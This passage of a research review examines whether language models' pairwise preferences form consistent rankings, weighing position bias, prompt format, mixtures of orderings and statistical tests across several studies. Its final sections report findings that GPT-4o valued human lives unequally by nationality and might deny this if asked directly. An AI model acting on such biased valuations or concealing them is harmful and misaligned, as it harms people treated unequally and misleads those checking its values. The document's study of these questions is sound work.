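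| Differences in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best far ahead of middle, middle far ahead of worst | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two similar, worst far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
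| All three similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, the rate of cycles falls from more than 20% when the answers appear in a random order to less than 2% when its preferences are averaged over both orders. With a random order, most of its preferences are close to 0 or 1, and averaging moves many of them to about 0.5. For over 96% of instructions, its preference in at least one of the three pairs depended on the order.

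A low rate of cycles doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences reflect other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers. Such a bias would produce a consistent ranking for a bad reason, as with the option that had the longest description.

GPT-4-Turbo produces more cycles when the answers are more similar. Cycles occurred on two of 805 instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 23 when they were close. The same tendency appears in the results for all 6,840 ways of picking three of the 20 models in order. This supports the suspicion that cycles mostly occur between options of nearly equal value.

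### Was position bias responsible?

Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on all three pairs were the same in both orders, and inconsistent if at least one changed. With three similar models, 217 instructions were consistent and 588 were inconsistent. Without the tie rule, the preferences formed a cycle on one of the consistent instructions (0.5%) and 22 of the inconsistent ones (3.7%).

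Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but isn't the only cause, because some cases remain when the order of the answers doesn't affect the judge's choice. They suggest that the judge may compare similar answers by criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors. This is possible, but a single instruction is very weak evidence for it.

It is also hard to attribute all the other 22 cycles to position bias. When two answers are almost equally good, their order is more likely to decide between them, but a cycle is also more likely for any other reason. Averaging the two orders has already removed any bonus that is the same in both. A strong bias can still push the averages so close to ½ that a tiny fluctuation between calls reverses the preference. Some of the 22 cycles could have arisen this way, and others could be genuine.

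Comparing a random answer order with averaging over both orders gives more direct evidence. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive results more often with the random order. The figure of 17% to 44% is the size of this difference, which was smallest when all three models were similar. These percentages use the tie rule, so they include ties as well as cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of non-transitive results, presumably because it created so many ties.

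One cycle in the study clearly came from the procedure. When the researchers used a random order and a single call for each comparison, the win rates over all the instructions formed a cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. When they used both orders and two calls per order, there were no such cycles among the 20 models. Even then, the rankings depended on which model served as the common opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every opponent.

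Telling GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, so its position bias became weaker, but it also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict. The extra cycles could also be noise. After writing out a verdict, a model usually puts almost all its probability on one letter. If it reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, the average probability will be very close to ½, and small fluctuations will decide the winner.

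### A measure that doesn't require a cycle

Counting cycles ignores how far a judge's preferences are from being transitive. A judge that always prefers A to B and B to C counts as cyclic whether it chooses A over C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure what they call soft non-transitivity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C should equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. They use this relation to predict each of the three probabilities from the other two, then average the Jensen–Shannon divergences between the predicted and observed values. The divergence is zero when the two match.

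For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers scored 0.50 against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. If one set of scores fit all the results, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. They scored 0.72, which is a slightly larger win than expected but does not create a cycle.

When judging individual instructions, GPT-4-Turbo had a soft non-transitivity of 0.112 if the three models were far apart and 0.143 if they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 in every condition.

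Position bias can raise this measure too. Suppose A is better than B by 3, B is better than C by 3, and the bonus for coming first is also 3. After averaging over both orders, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Those rates predict that A will beat C 90% of the time, but it actually does so 98% of the time. The judge's ranking is consistent, and the discrepancy comes entirely from averaging probabilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high score may therefore largely reflect its position bias.

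Both judges are very old, so the measured rates may not apply to current models. But the problem with the tie rule doesn't depend on the model, and it could affect any study that averages over both orders and then treats close results as ties.

### Tversky's gambles in six formats

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tests ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on choices between gambles. Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, so they are also far behind current ones. But the study is unusual because it uses the same gambles and much the same statistics as the research on people.

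The gambles came in five sets of five, three based on Tversky's and two from a later study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Each prompt described two gambles and ended with the words "I choose Gamble", so the model's next token was its choice. The chance of winning was written as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, a number followed by "dollars", or a number with a dollar sign, which made six formats. In each format, each model was given both orders of all ten pairs in every set, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

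Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors for every combination of language model, set and format. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of orderings with that same statistical model. They treated a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were that low. Ten were evidence against a mixture of orderings, and one was evidence against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which are trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Only one of the 11 came from Tversky's original five gambles.

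Six of the 11 violations came from the format with percentages and dollar signs. If the format made no difference, we would expect about two. In one of Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's sets, all four violations occurred with percentages and none with fractions, although 7/24 and 29.17% describe the same chance. This looks like an effect of format, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because so many of the violations came from a single model.

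Song and colleagues' table of gambles also contains a puzzle. Its second Tversky set is:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 10/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 12/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.24 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

D has the same chance of winning as B but a smaller prize, and C has a higher chance and a larger prize than both D and E. That removes the trade-off between chance and prize in Tversky's design. He doubled the steps in probability for this set, so D and E should presumably have chances of 14/24 and 16/24. The table instead gives their chances from his first set, which suggests a copying mistake. The mistake matters only if the models saw these gambles, in which case three of the 11 violations come from a set that doesn't test what Tversky intended.

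A more serious problem with the low number of violations is that Song and colleagues combined the two orders before testing for transitivity. A model that always answered "1" would choose each gamble in 10 of the 20 combined answers for every pair, regardless of what the gambles were.

Such a model would do very well on the test, because a set in which every probability is one half lies in the middle of the 5% of possible sets that fit a mixture of orderings. With 20 answers per pair, the Bayes factor in favour of a mixture would be close to 20. For weak stochastic transitivity it would be 1, which is no evidence either way. The mixture would therefore be the best-supported model, as Song and colleagues consistently found for the base versions, which have had no extra training in conversation. Their apparent transitivity may be real, but a strong position bias could produce the same result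 in the combined answers.

### Position bias in newer models

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias directly in their tests of June 2026. They offered each model two identical portfolios, one labelled A and the other B. A model with no position bias would give each letter half of the probability. Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave one letter more than 95% on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split. Of the seven models whose scores the researchers could read, all but Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

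These biases are less alarming than they sound, because a model has to choose something when the options are identical. Buchanan and Foster report that position stopped deciding the choice once the portfolios really differed. Qwen 3 14B's bias between identical portfolios was equivalent to a gap of about 7.6 in its scores, which would normally require an increase of about 12 percentage points in expected return. If the bonus had been that large in every pair, position would have decided many of them. In these models, then, the bonus seems to shrink when the options really differ, unlike the constant bonus in the example.

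Position bias can't easily explain the cycles that remained. For the seven models with readable scores, the researchers removed the effect of position from each pair, and there was no sampling error. The third choice still contradicted the first two in up to 4.3% of chains. Only Llama 3.1 70B had no contradictions. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate of one in seven is less informative because its provider hides the scores. The researchers estimated the rate from repeated answers, so some of the contradictions could be sampling error.

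The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable than their order. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. This should not have affected the odds between the original two, but it changed them in every model. The average effect on Gemma 4 was roughly enough to turn an even split into 94% to 6%. Models with a strong position bias also tended to be more sensitive to the extra portfolio.

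Researchers could also let a model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models compare 16 values in pairs, using five wordings that treat both values alike. One version adds the answers "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide", so that a model with no preference doesn't have to choose by position. But allowing ties doesn't necessarily reduce non-transitivity as Xu and colleagues count it, because a model can declare inconsistent ties. When they let GPT-4-Turbo reason and then declare a tie, the number of non-transitive results, even without their tie rule, rose from 47 to 92.

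### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied choices that determined what the model did next. They gave 20 models pairs of questions or pairs of work tasks. Each model had to begin its reply by choosing one, then answer that question or start that task. The 900 pairs of questions covered subjects from troubleshooting to relationship advice, and the 720 pairs of tasks came from different industries. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences.

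A decline in position bias could explain part of this trend. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models, and they randomised the order of the options, which can turn a strong position bias into cycles. They corrected their measure of preference strength by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position. But fitted scores can't reveal cycles, so cycles have to be counted from the choices themselves, which position bias can still affect. Asking about every pair in both orders would show how much of the trend remains without position bias.

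Another reason for caution is that many of the comparisons were easy. The most and least popular kinds of question were usually more than 600 Elo points apart, so a model would choose the more popular kind about 97% of the time, and cycles were unlikely.

The strongest model in the study was GPT-5.4. There don't appear to be any published cycle rates for frontier models released since then.

### Asking a different kind of question

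Swapping two options or adding a dollar sign is a small change. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, made much larger ones. He asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, about 15 outcomes that might matter to the welfare of an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. He used five formats and repeated each measurement five times:

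- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- a game in which the model collects points but pays a penalty for taking the most, with the severity of the penalty in numbers
- the same kind of game with the severity in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a question about which of two outcomes the model would choose

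Hung then separated the differences between models into a part that stayed the same in every format and a part that changed with the format. Their variances were 0.0279 and 0.1963, so the share that depended on the format was

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

Some cycles would appear to depend on the question's format even if the format made no difference, because the measurements are noisy. In 200 simulated studies with no format effect, the share of such cycles averaged 27.8% and reached 44.2% at most, far below the real share.

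The 87.6% covers only differences between models and leaves out any preferences they all share. It is also based on only five of the eight models. Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes because too many of their answers were unusable. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions. Refusals also varied with the format and were especially common when the question asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

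Averaged over the models, the forced choices and the predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two games correlated with each other at 0.86. But the forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the game that used numbers, and at −0.29 with the one that used words. Hung warns that the negative figure might come from a reversed scale, since he had to write part of that game's wording himself.

Choosing between two outcomes is a different task from deciding how many points to give up to avoid one of them, and a model could reasonably respond differently. A low correlation between formats therefore doesn't prove that either result is an artefact, but it does mean that a ranking from one format is a poor guide to the ranking from another. Only one of the 15 outcomes, keeping or losing human oversight, showed differences between models that were reliable enough across formats to meet the usual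 standard for decisions about individual cases.

Hung doesn't report how many cycles there were, and most of his formats couldn't have produced one. The games and the exchange rates give each outcome a single number, so any ranking based on them is transitive. He also converted the forced and predicted choices into scores using a Thurstonian model, which rules out cycles too. To find out whether a cycle survives a change of format, researchers would need to ask for choices between two options in several formats and examine those choices before fitting any scores.

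## Can several consistent orderings inside one model produce a cycle?

A cycle can persist through every change of format and still not be genuine. The adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' story had a consistent ranking each day, but the ranking changed from day to day, and her choices over the term formed a cycle. Chawla and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that something similar happens in language models. Models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree, and then from many raters' judgements, so a single model may contain several points of view, each with its own ordering. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts".

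Several consistent orderings inside one model can produce a weak cycle like the one in Llama 3.2 1B, but it is much less clear that they explain the cycles in larger models. Chawla and colleagues' main test detects something weaker than a cycle, and a more direct test on five other models gave mostly evidence against this explanation.

### Jokes, accidents, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models made four kinds of choice:

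- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, using characters from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays)

Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

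One example of a cycle comes from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It chooses to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman over sacrificing the athlete.

### The test for a single scale

The researchers measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles like this one. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how often the model makes each choice. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The reasoning is that A and C are further apart than either of the other pairs, so the choice between them should be at least as clear.

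To apply the condition, Chawla and colleagues first calculate each item's Borda count, its average share of wins against the other 49 items. They put every set of three items in order of Borda count, from i to j to k, and compute

deficit = max( max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k), 0 ),

where p(i,j) is the share of times the model chose i over j. If the model in the example chose A over C only 75% of the time, the deficit would be 0.05. The final measure is the average over all 19,600 sets of three.

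Sampling error alone would produce some deficits, so the researchers estimate how large the average deficit would be if the model had a single scale of scores. They fit a curve that predicts how often i beats j from the difference between their Borda counts. The curve can have any shape that never falls as the difference grows. They then use the curve to generate 1,000 artificial data sets, with as many answers per pair as in the real data. If almost none of these has an average deficit as large as the real one, they reject the single scale. The test is approximate because Borda counts are a good substitute for the unknown scores only when those scores are fairly close together.

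The single scale failed in nearly all the combinations of model and task.

### Why failing the test is not a cycle

Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C 70%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the majority choices still form the ranking A, B, C. Song and colleagues point out that weak stochastic transitivity is enough for a set of utilities to match the majority choices. A large deficit in strong stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't establish that there is a cycle.

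It doesn't establish that there are several orderings either. The test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, but a model may be much less certain about some items than about others. Suppose it scores city A at 2 and city B at 1, each with a spread of 0.5, and scores an unfamiliar city C at 0 with a spread of 5. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to their data, these scores give the following results:

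| Choice | Share |
|---|---|
| A over B | 92% |
| B over C | 58% |
| A over C | 65% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% in the last row. The model falls far short of that, although its average scores form a single ranking and its majority choices match that ranking. Chawla and colleagues mention Mazeika and colleagues' approach as an example of the single-ranking view, but their own test doesn't rule out a version of that approach with a separate spread for each item.

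They tried to rule out the question's format as the cause by repeating the test separately for each wording and order. In the reported results, the deficits were larger than those in the simulations in all eight conditions. For gpt-oss-20b on the Moral Machine, the median excess was 0.026.

But fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. In half of these conditions, the item with the lower number always came first. A bonus for the first option can then produce a cycle, as in the earlier example, so a model with only one ordering could fail the control.

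The analysis that combines both orders is a better safeguard. If the bonus is the same for every pair, the combined share rises with the difference between the scores, so the bonus can't cause a deficit, but a bonus that varies between pairs can. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's, with no position bonus for that pair, and 2 higher than C's, with a bonus of 6. The model will choose A over B 73% of the time but A over C only 51%. Chawla and colleagues also describe an analysis that gives the two orders exactly equal weight, but they don't report its results. These would probably differ little from the combined results, since they asked equally often in each order.

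### How a mixture can produce a cycle

The explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer is a mixture Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that for each answer, the language model first picks one of several orderings, then chooses according to that ordering's scores:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). αₖ is the probability that the model picks at random, regardless of the scores. It accounts for responses in which the model says it can't decide and is choosing randomly.

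Two orderings can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a model follows the ordering A, B, C 40% of the time, with score gaps so large that it almost always picks the higher-scoring option. The other 60% of the time it follows C, B, A, with neighbouring scores only 1 apart.

| Choice | When following A, B, C | When following C, B, A | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 27% | 56% |
| B over C | 100% | 27% | 56% |
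| C over A | 0% | 88% | 53% |

The model is less decisive when it follows C, B, A, so the rarer ordering, A, B, C, wins the two close comparisons, A against B and B against C. It loses the wide comparison, A against C, because C, B, A gives a clearer answer there. If the model were equally decisive in both orderings, the more common one would win every pair and there would be no cycle.

### How many orderings did the models have?

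Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings, with a statistical prior that favours fewer. They summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the share of the time the model uses ordering k. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
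|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fits marked with an asterisk didn't converge properly, and neither did two others in the study. The highest numbers, 4.89 and 4.86, are also doubtful because they are almost at the limit of five. In tests on artificial data from a known mixture, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five.

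Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. This resembles the ordering behind 59% of the human answers. Another 26% of the human answers followed an ordering that puts people of high status first, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 3 12B's orderings resemble neither, and under one of them the model spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

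The results in the table are hard to reconcile with the test for a single scale. One ordering was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers on the Moral Machine, but its median excess deficit within fixed wordings and orders was 0.033, higher than that of gpt-oss-20b, which required nearly four orderings. One ordering was also enough for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, and its excess was 0.077. If the fits are right, several orderings can't explain these excesses. Position bias might, because it affects each fixed order but partly cancels out in the combined answers used for the mixture.

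### Does the mixture predict new choices?

A model with five sets of scores will fit the data better than a model with one, whether or not the extra orderings are real. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as both a standard Bradley–Terry model and a version of it with random picks added. The mixture improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

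The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute this to the models having close to one ordering on those tasks, but they estimated more than one ordering in five of the seven models on jokes and in at least four on populations. The extra orderings in those models apparently did little to improve the predictions.

Better predictions also don't show that a mixture is the right alternative to a single scale. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with a model that gives each item its own spread, or with one that allows real cycles. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes others, including a Bradley–Terry model with two scores per item and models in which the comparisons depend on one another.

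Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate several orderings from correlated noise. For example, a model's scores for a male doctor and a female doctor might rise and fall together. The difference between the two doctors would then vary less than the difference between either doctor and an athlete, and this can cause a deficit even if the model has only one underlying scale.

They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the orderings independently. They suggest looking for matching themes in the models' written reasoning or matching patterns inside the network. It would be simpler to check whether each ordering corresponds to a particular wording of the question. For example, a model may well judge jokes differently when it is playing a professional comedian.

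### Confusion about facts

The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so when a model has several orderings on these tasks, they can't simply reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings, which together account for 41% of its answers. In its most common ordering, Denver is 41st. Of the sets of three that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. (An appendix gives this model's overall violation rate as 42%, so the paper must count violations in more than one way.) Qwen 2.5 14B has the same problem with Louisville.

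One such city is enough to cause a violation. Suppose a model always ranks X as larger than Y, but places Denver above both 40% of the time and below both the other 60%. It chooses X over Y every time, but X over Denver only 60% of the time. Only Denver's position in the ordering changes, and there is no cycle or conflict of values.

On half-lives, Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective number of 4.48, while three models had a single ordering. A single ordering doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suspect that models with partial knowledge are confused in several persistent ways, while those with very little use one uninformative ranking.

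They interpret several orderings as confusion on the factual tasks and as competing systems of value on the moral one, but the statistics are the same in both cases. A model could be as uncertain about where an executive belongs in the Moral Machine as DeepSeek-R1 is about Denver. To show that two orderings represent different values, researchers would need to find many items that change position together, in a way that makes moral sense. The human answers fit this pattern fairly well, with one ordering that protects the vulnerable and another that protects people of high status, but Gemma 3 12B's do not.

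### A test that could refute the mixture

The triangle inequality is a much more direct test, because any mixture of consistent orderings must satisfy it, including orderings with Bradley–Terry noise. A Bradley–Terry model behaves as if it adds a random amount to each item's score and picks the higher total, and the totals of any three items form a ranking. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) traces this equivalence between random scores and mixtures of rankings to work by Block and Marschak in 1960. Random picks also satisfy the inequality, since three probabilities of one half add up to only 1.5.

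If three of a model's choice probabilities in a cycle clearly added up to more than 2, the mixture account would therefore be wrong for that model. Chawla and colleagues don't report this test, even in their appendices. They give the deficits and a related measure based on multiplying probabilities, but neither shows whether any sum exceeds 2. If gpt-oss-20b made each of the first two choices in its cycle 60% of the time, a mixture could produce the last choice at most 80% of the time.

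In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture account on five other models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models, which answered without reasoning first, judged which of two acts was morally worse, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon or a woman throwing her cat across the room. There were six sets of seven acts, with one act for each of seven moral principles, so each set had 21 pairs. The researchers tested each order of presentation separately, which gave 60 sets of choice probabilities across the five models.

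With seven options, the triangle inequalities are necessary for a mixture but no longer sufficient. Wasson and colleagues checked whether some weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce all 21 probabilities, and it did in only 13 of the 60 cases. In 24 of the 47 cases that no mixture fitted, the majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity.

This result counts against the mixture account, but position bias could explain much of it. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, it almost completely reversed Grok's ranking.

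The test also rejects some choices that look consistent. In one of its sets, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed. A model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99%, and C over A 3% would exceed the limit by 0.01. Most people would say this model has one ranking and makes occasional errors. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so sampling error can't explain such a small breach, and they don't say how large a breach had to be to count.

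Averaged over all six sets and both orders, the probabilities of four of the five models fitted a mixture. But averaging can create a fit where there was none, as with Gemini, whose average fitted although none of its 12 separate sets did. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so one could remove the effect of position from the underlying scores, as Buchanan and Foster do, and test each set again.

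(The two studies use "random utility" differently. Chawla and colleagues mean a single scale with noise, while Wasson and colleagues mean any mixture of orderings.)

### The Llama cycle

Ensign's cycle in Llama 3.2 1B easily satisfies the triangle inequality, assuming the probability missing from each pair would be divided in the same proportion as the rest.

| Choice | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
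| "a problem" over "night" | 0.493 / (0.493 + 0.434) | 0.532 |
| "night" over "a party" | 0.424 / (0.424 + 0.370) | 0.534 |
| "a party" over "a problem" | 0.482 / (0.482 + 0.422) | 0.533 |

The sum is 1.60. Even if all the missing probability went to the favoured question in each pair, the sum would be only 1.77. The cycle itself depends more on the assumption, because all three majorities would disappear if the missing probability went to the other question.

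A mixture of rankings that fits is easy to find. Three rankings of the questions each agree with two of the three choices in the cycle: problem, night, party; night, party, problem; and party, problem, night. If the model used each of these 20% of the time and each of the other three rankings 13.3% of the time, it would make each choice in the cycle 53.3% of the time.

A mixture of orderings can explain this cycle, but that is very weak evidence that it does. A model that never used a ranking and had only slight preferences would produce the same numbers. Since Llama's choice is a single token, there is no earlier random step in which it could have picked a ranking. The mixture therefore describes the probabilities but not how the model produced them. In a model that reasons before answering, the first few sentences could commit it to one way of judging the options, which is much closer to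 picking an ordering.

### Looking for one ordering at work

Researchers usually ask a model each question in a new conversation, and the model may follow a different ordering in each one. So the answers show how often the model makes each choice, but not which three choices it would make under a single ordering.

Very different mixtures can also produce the same percentages. A model that follows the ordering A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair. So does a model that divides its answers equally between B, A, C and C, A, B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify such a mixture, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options. Chawla and colleagues' estimates of particular orderings depend on their assumption that each ordering has Bradley–Terry scores.

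Asking all three questions in one conversation would provide the missing information. If Llama answered Ensign's three questions independently, with the probabilities in the table, its answers would form a cycle in one direction or the other about 25% of the time. If it picked one ranking for each conversation and kept to it, its answers would never form a cycle. A model that really had cyclic preferences could repeat the same cycle across conversations, as Birnbaum's most consistent student did.

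Song and colleagues, who also asked every question separately, suggest testing choices across a longer history. But the model can then see its earlier answers. Having chosen A over B and B over C, it may choose A over C just to be consistent, even if it would have chosen C in a new conversation. Seeing a third option may also change how it compares the other two. Researchers could measure the effect of the earlier answers by changing them. If the model's third choice follows whatever answers they insert, its consistency comes from those answers and not from an ordering it already had.

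Another way is to copy the conversation. The model first writes a few sentences about what matters in choices of this kind, without seeing any of the options. Researchers then make three copies of the conversation and ask about a different pair in each. All three copies share whatever ordering the opening encouraged, but none contains an earlier choice for the model to imitate. If cycles were much rarer than in unrelated conversations, that would be good evidence that the model can follow different orderings on different occasions. It would not show whether the model does so without being asked to write an opening first.

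## Do models read unstated features into the options?

A cycle could also arise while the model's ranking stays the same. The model may assume something about an option that the description leaves out, and assume something else when the alternative is different. In a mixture of orderings, by contrast, the options stay the same and the ranking changes.

Models seem to read unstated features into the options, since their choices reflect likely consequences that nobody mentioned. It is much less clear whether this has caused any of their preference cycles. To find out, researchers would have to change the suspected feature while keeping everything else the same.

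### What the question asks the model to imagine

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* encourages the model to read unstated features into the options. Mazeika and colleagues tell the model that two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. Each option is a single line, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth, so the model has to infer the rest.

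The researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 and asked about each pair in both orders. Even the best models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders, which the researchers interpret as expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and always chose the car over $1,000. Counting same-letter answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

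The researchers started with a random set of pairs and fitted the Thurstonian model. They then asked about outcomes that had similar utilities and had been compared only a few times, and fitted the model again. Among the 23 language models they tested, those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fewer cycles, and a single scale of utilities predicted their choices better.

They also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on the format of the question. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, used labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the question after long passages of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence against many format artefacts, but it doesn't show whether the models read unstated features into the options, because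 a model can make the same assumptions about an outcome in Korean as in English.

Other results in the paper suggest that models do take implications into account. In the more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was, even though the prompt didn't list the candidates or their chances. The utility of some situations also depended on what they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

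### Lives in different countries

The paper's most controversial result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries survive. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States were equivalent to one in Japan. The model also valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers point out that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

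These ratios can make a small difference look very large. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of 10 to 1 if a is 0.1, but only 1.6 to 1 if a is 0.5. A model whose preferences depend little on the number of people has a small a, so even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

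In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that GPT-4o might be reacting to news about the world, not valuing the lives themselves. Suppose you learn that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria. This is good news, because malaria is common there and often fatal. If you learn the same about someone in the United States, you would be surprised that they had malaria at all, and you might worry about an outbreak. You could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that American lives are worth less.

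The researchers replied that they had meant the model to compare two pieces of news against an assumed background. They still thought it fair to describe the result as valuing some lives above others. They also argued that malaria was a misleading example, because their prompts mentioned only terminal illness, which exists everywhere. In some prompts they had added that the people "would otherwise die", to check whether differences in healthcare affected the answers.

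The critic also reran the comparison with a prompt stating that only one of the two outcomes would happen, and the gaps between countries became much smaller. From the published code, the critic inferred that the paper's chart probably came from the version without "would otherwise die".

If GPT-4o simply valued Japanese lives more, this clarification shouldn't have made much difference. The rerun suggests that a large part of the gap came from how the model interpreted the question. It isn't conclusive, because the new prompt was also longer, and any added text might have changed the answers. The reply about terminal illness is also only partly convincing. If many people in one country recover from terminal illness, a reader might well infer that doctors there have found a new treatment.

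### How an assumption can produce a cycle

Inferring unstated facts from an outcome doesn't by itself produce a cycle. If a model always takes a malaria case in the United States to mean an outbreak, it will give that outcome a lower value in every comparison. The exchange rates may then be misleading, but the choices still form a ranking.

A cycle requires the assumption to change from pair to pair. Imagine a model that prefers to save more people, but notices how unusual a disease is only when the same disease appears in two countries:

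| Pair | What the model considers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A: 12 Americans survive malaria; B: 11 Americans survive heart attacks | number of people | A |
| B: 11 Americans survive heart attacks; C: 10 Nigerians survive malaria | number of people | B |
| C: 10 Nigerians survive malaria; A: 12 Americans survive malaria | possible American outbreak | C |

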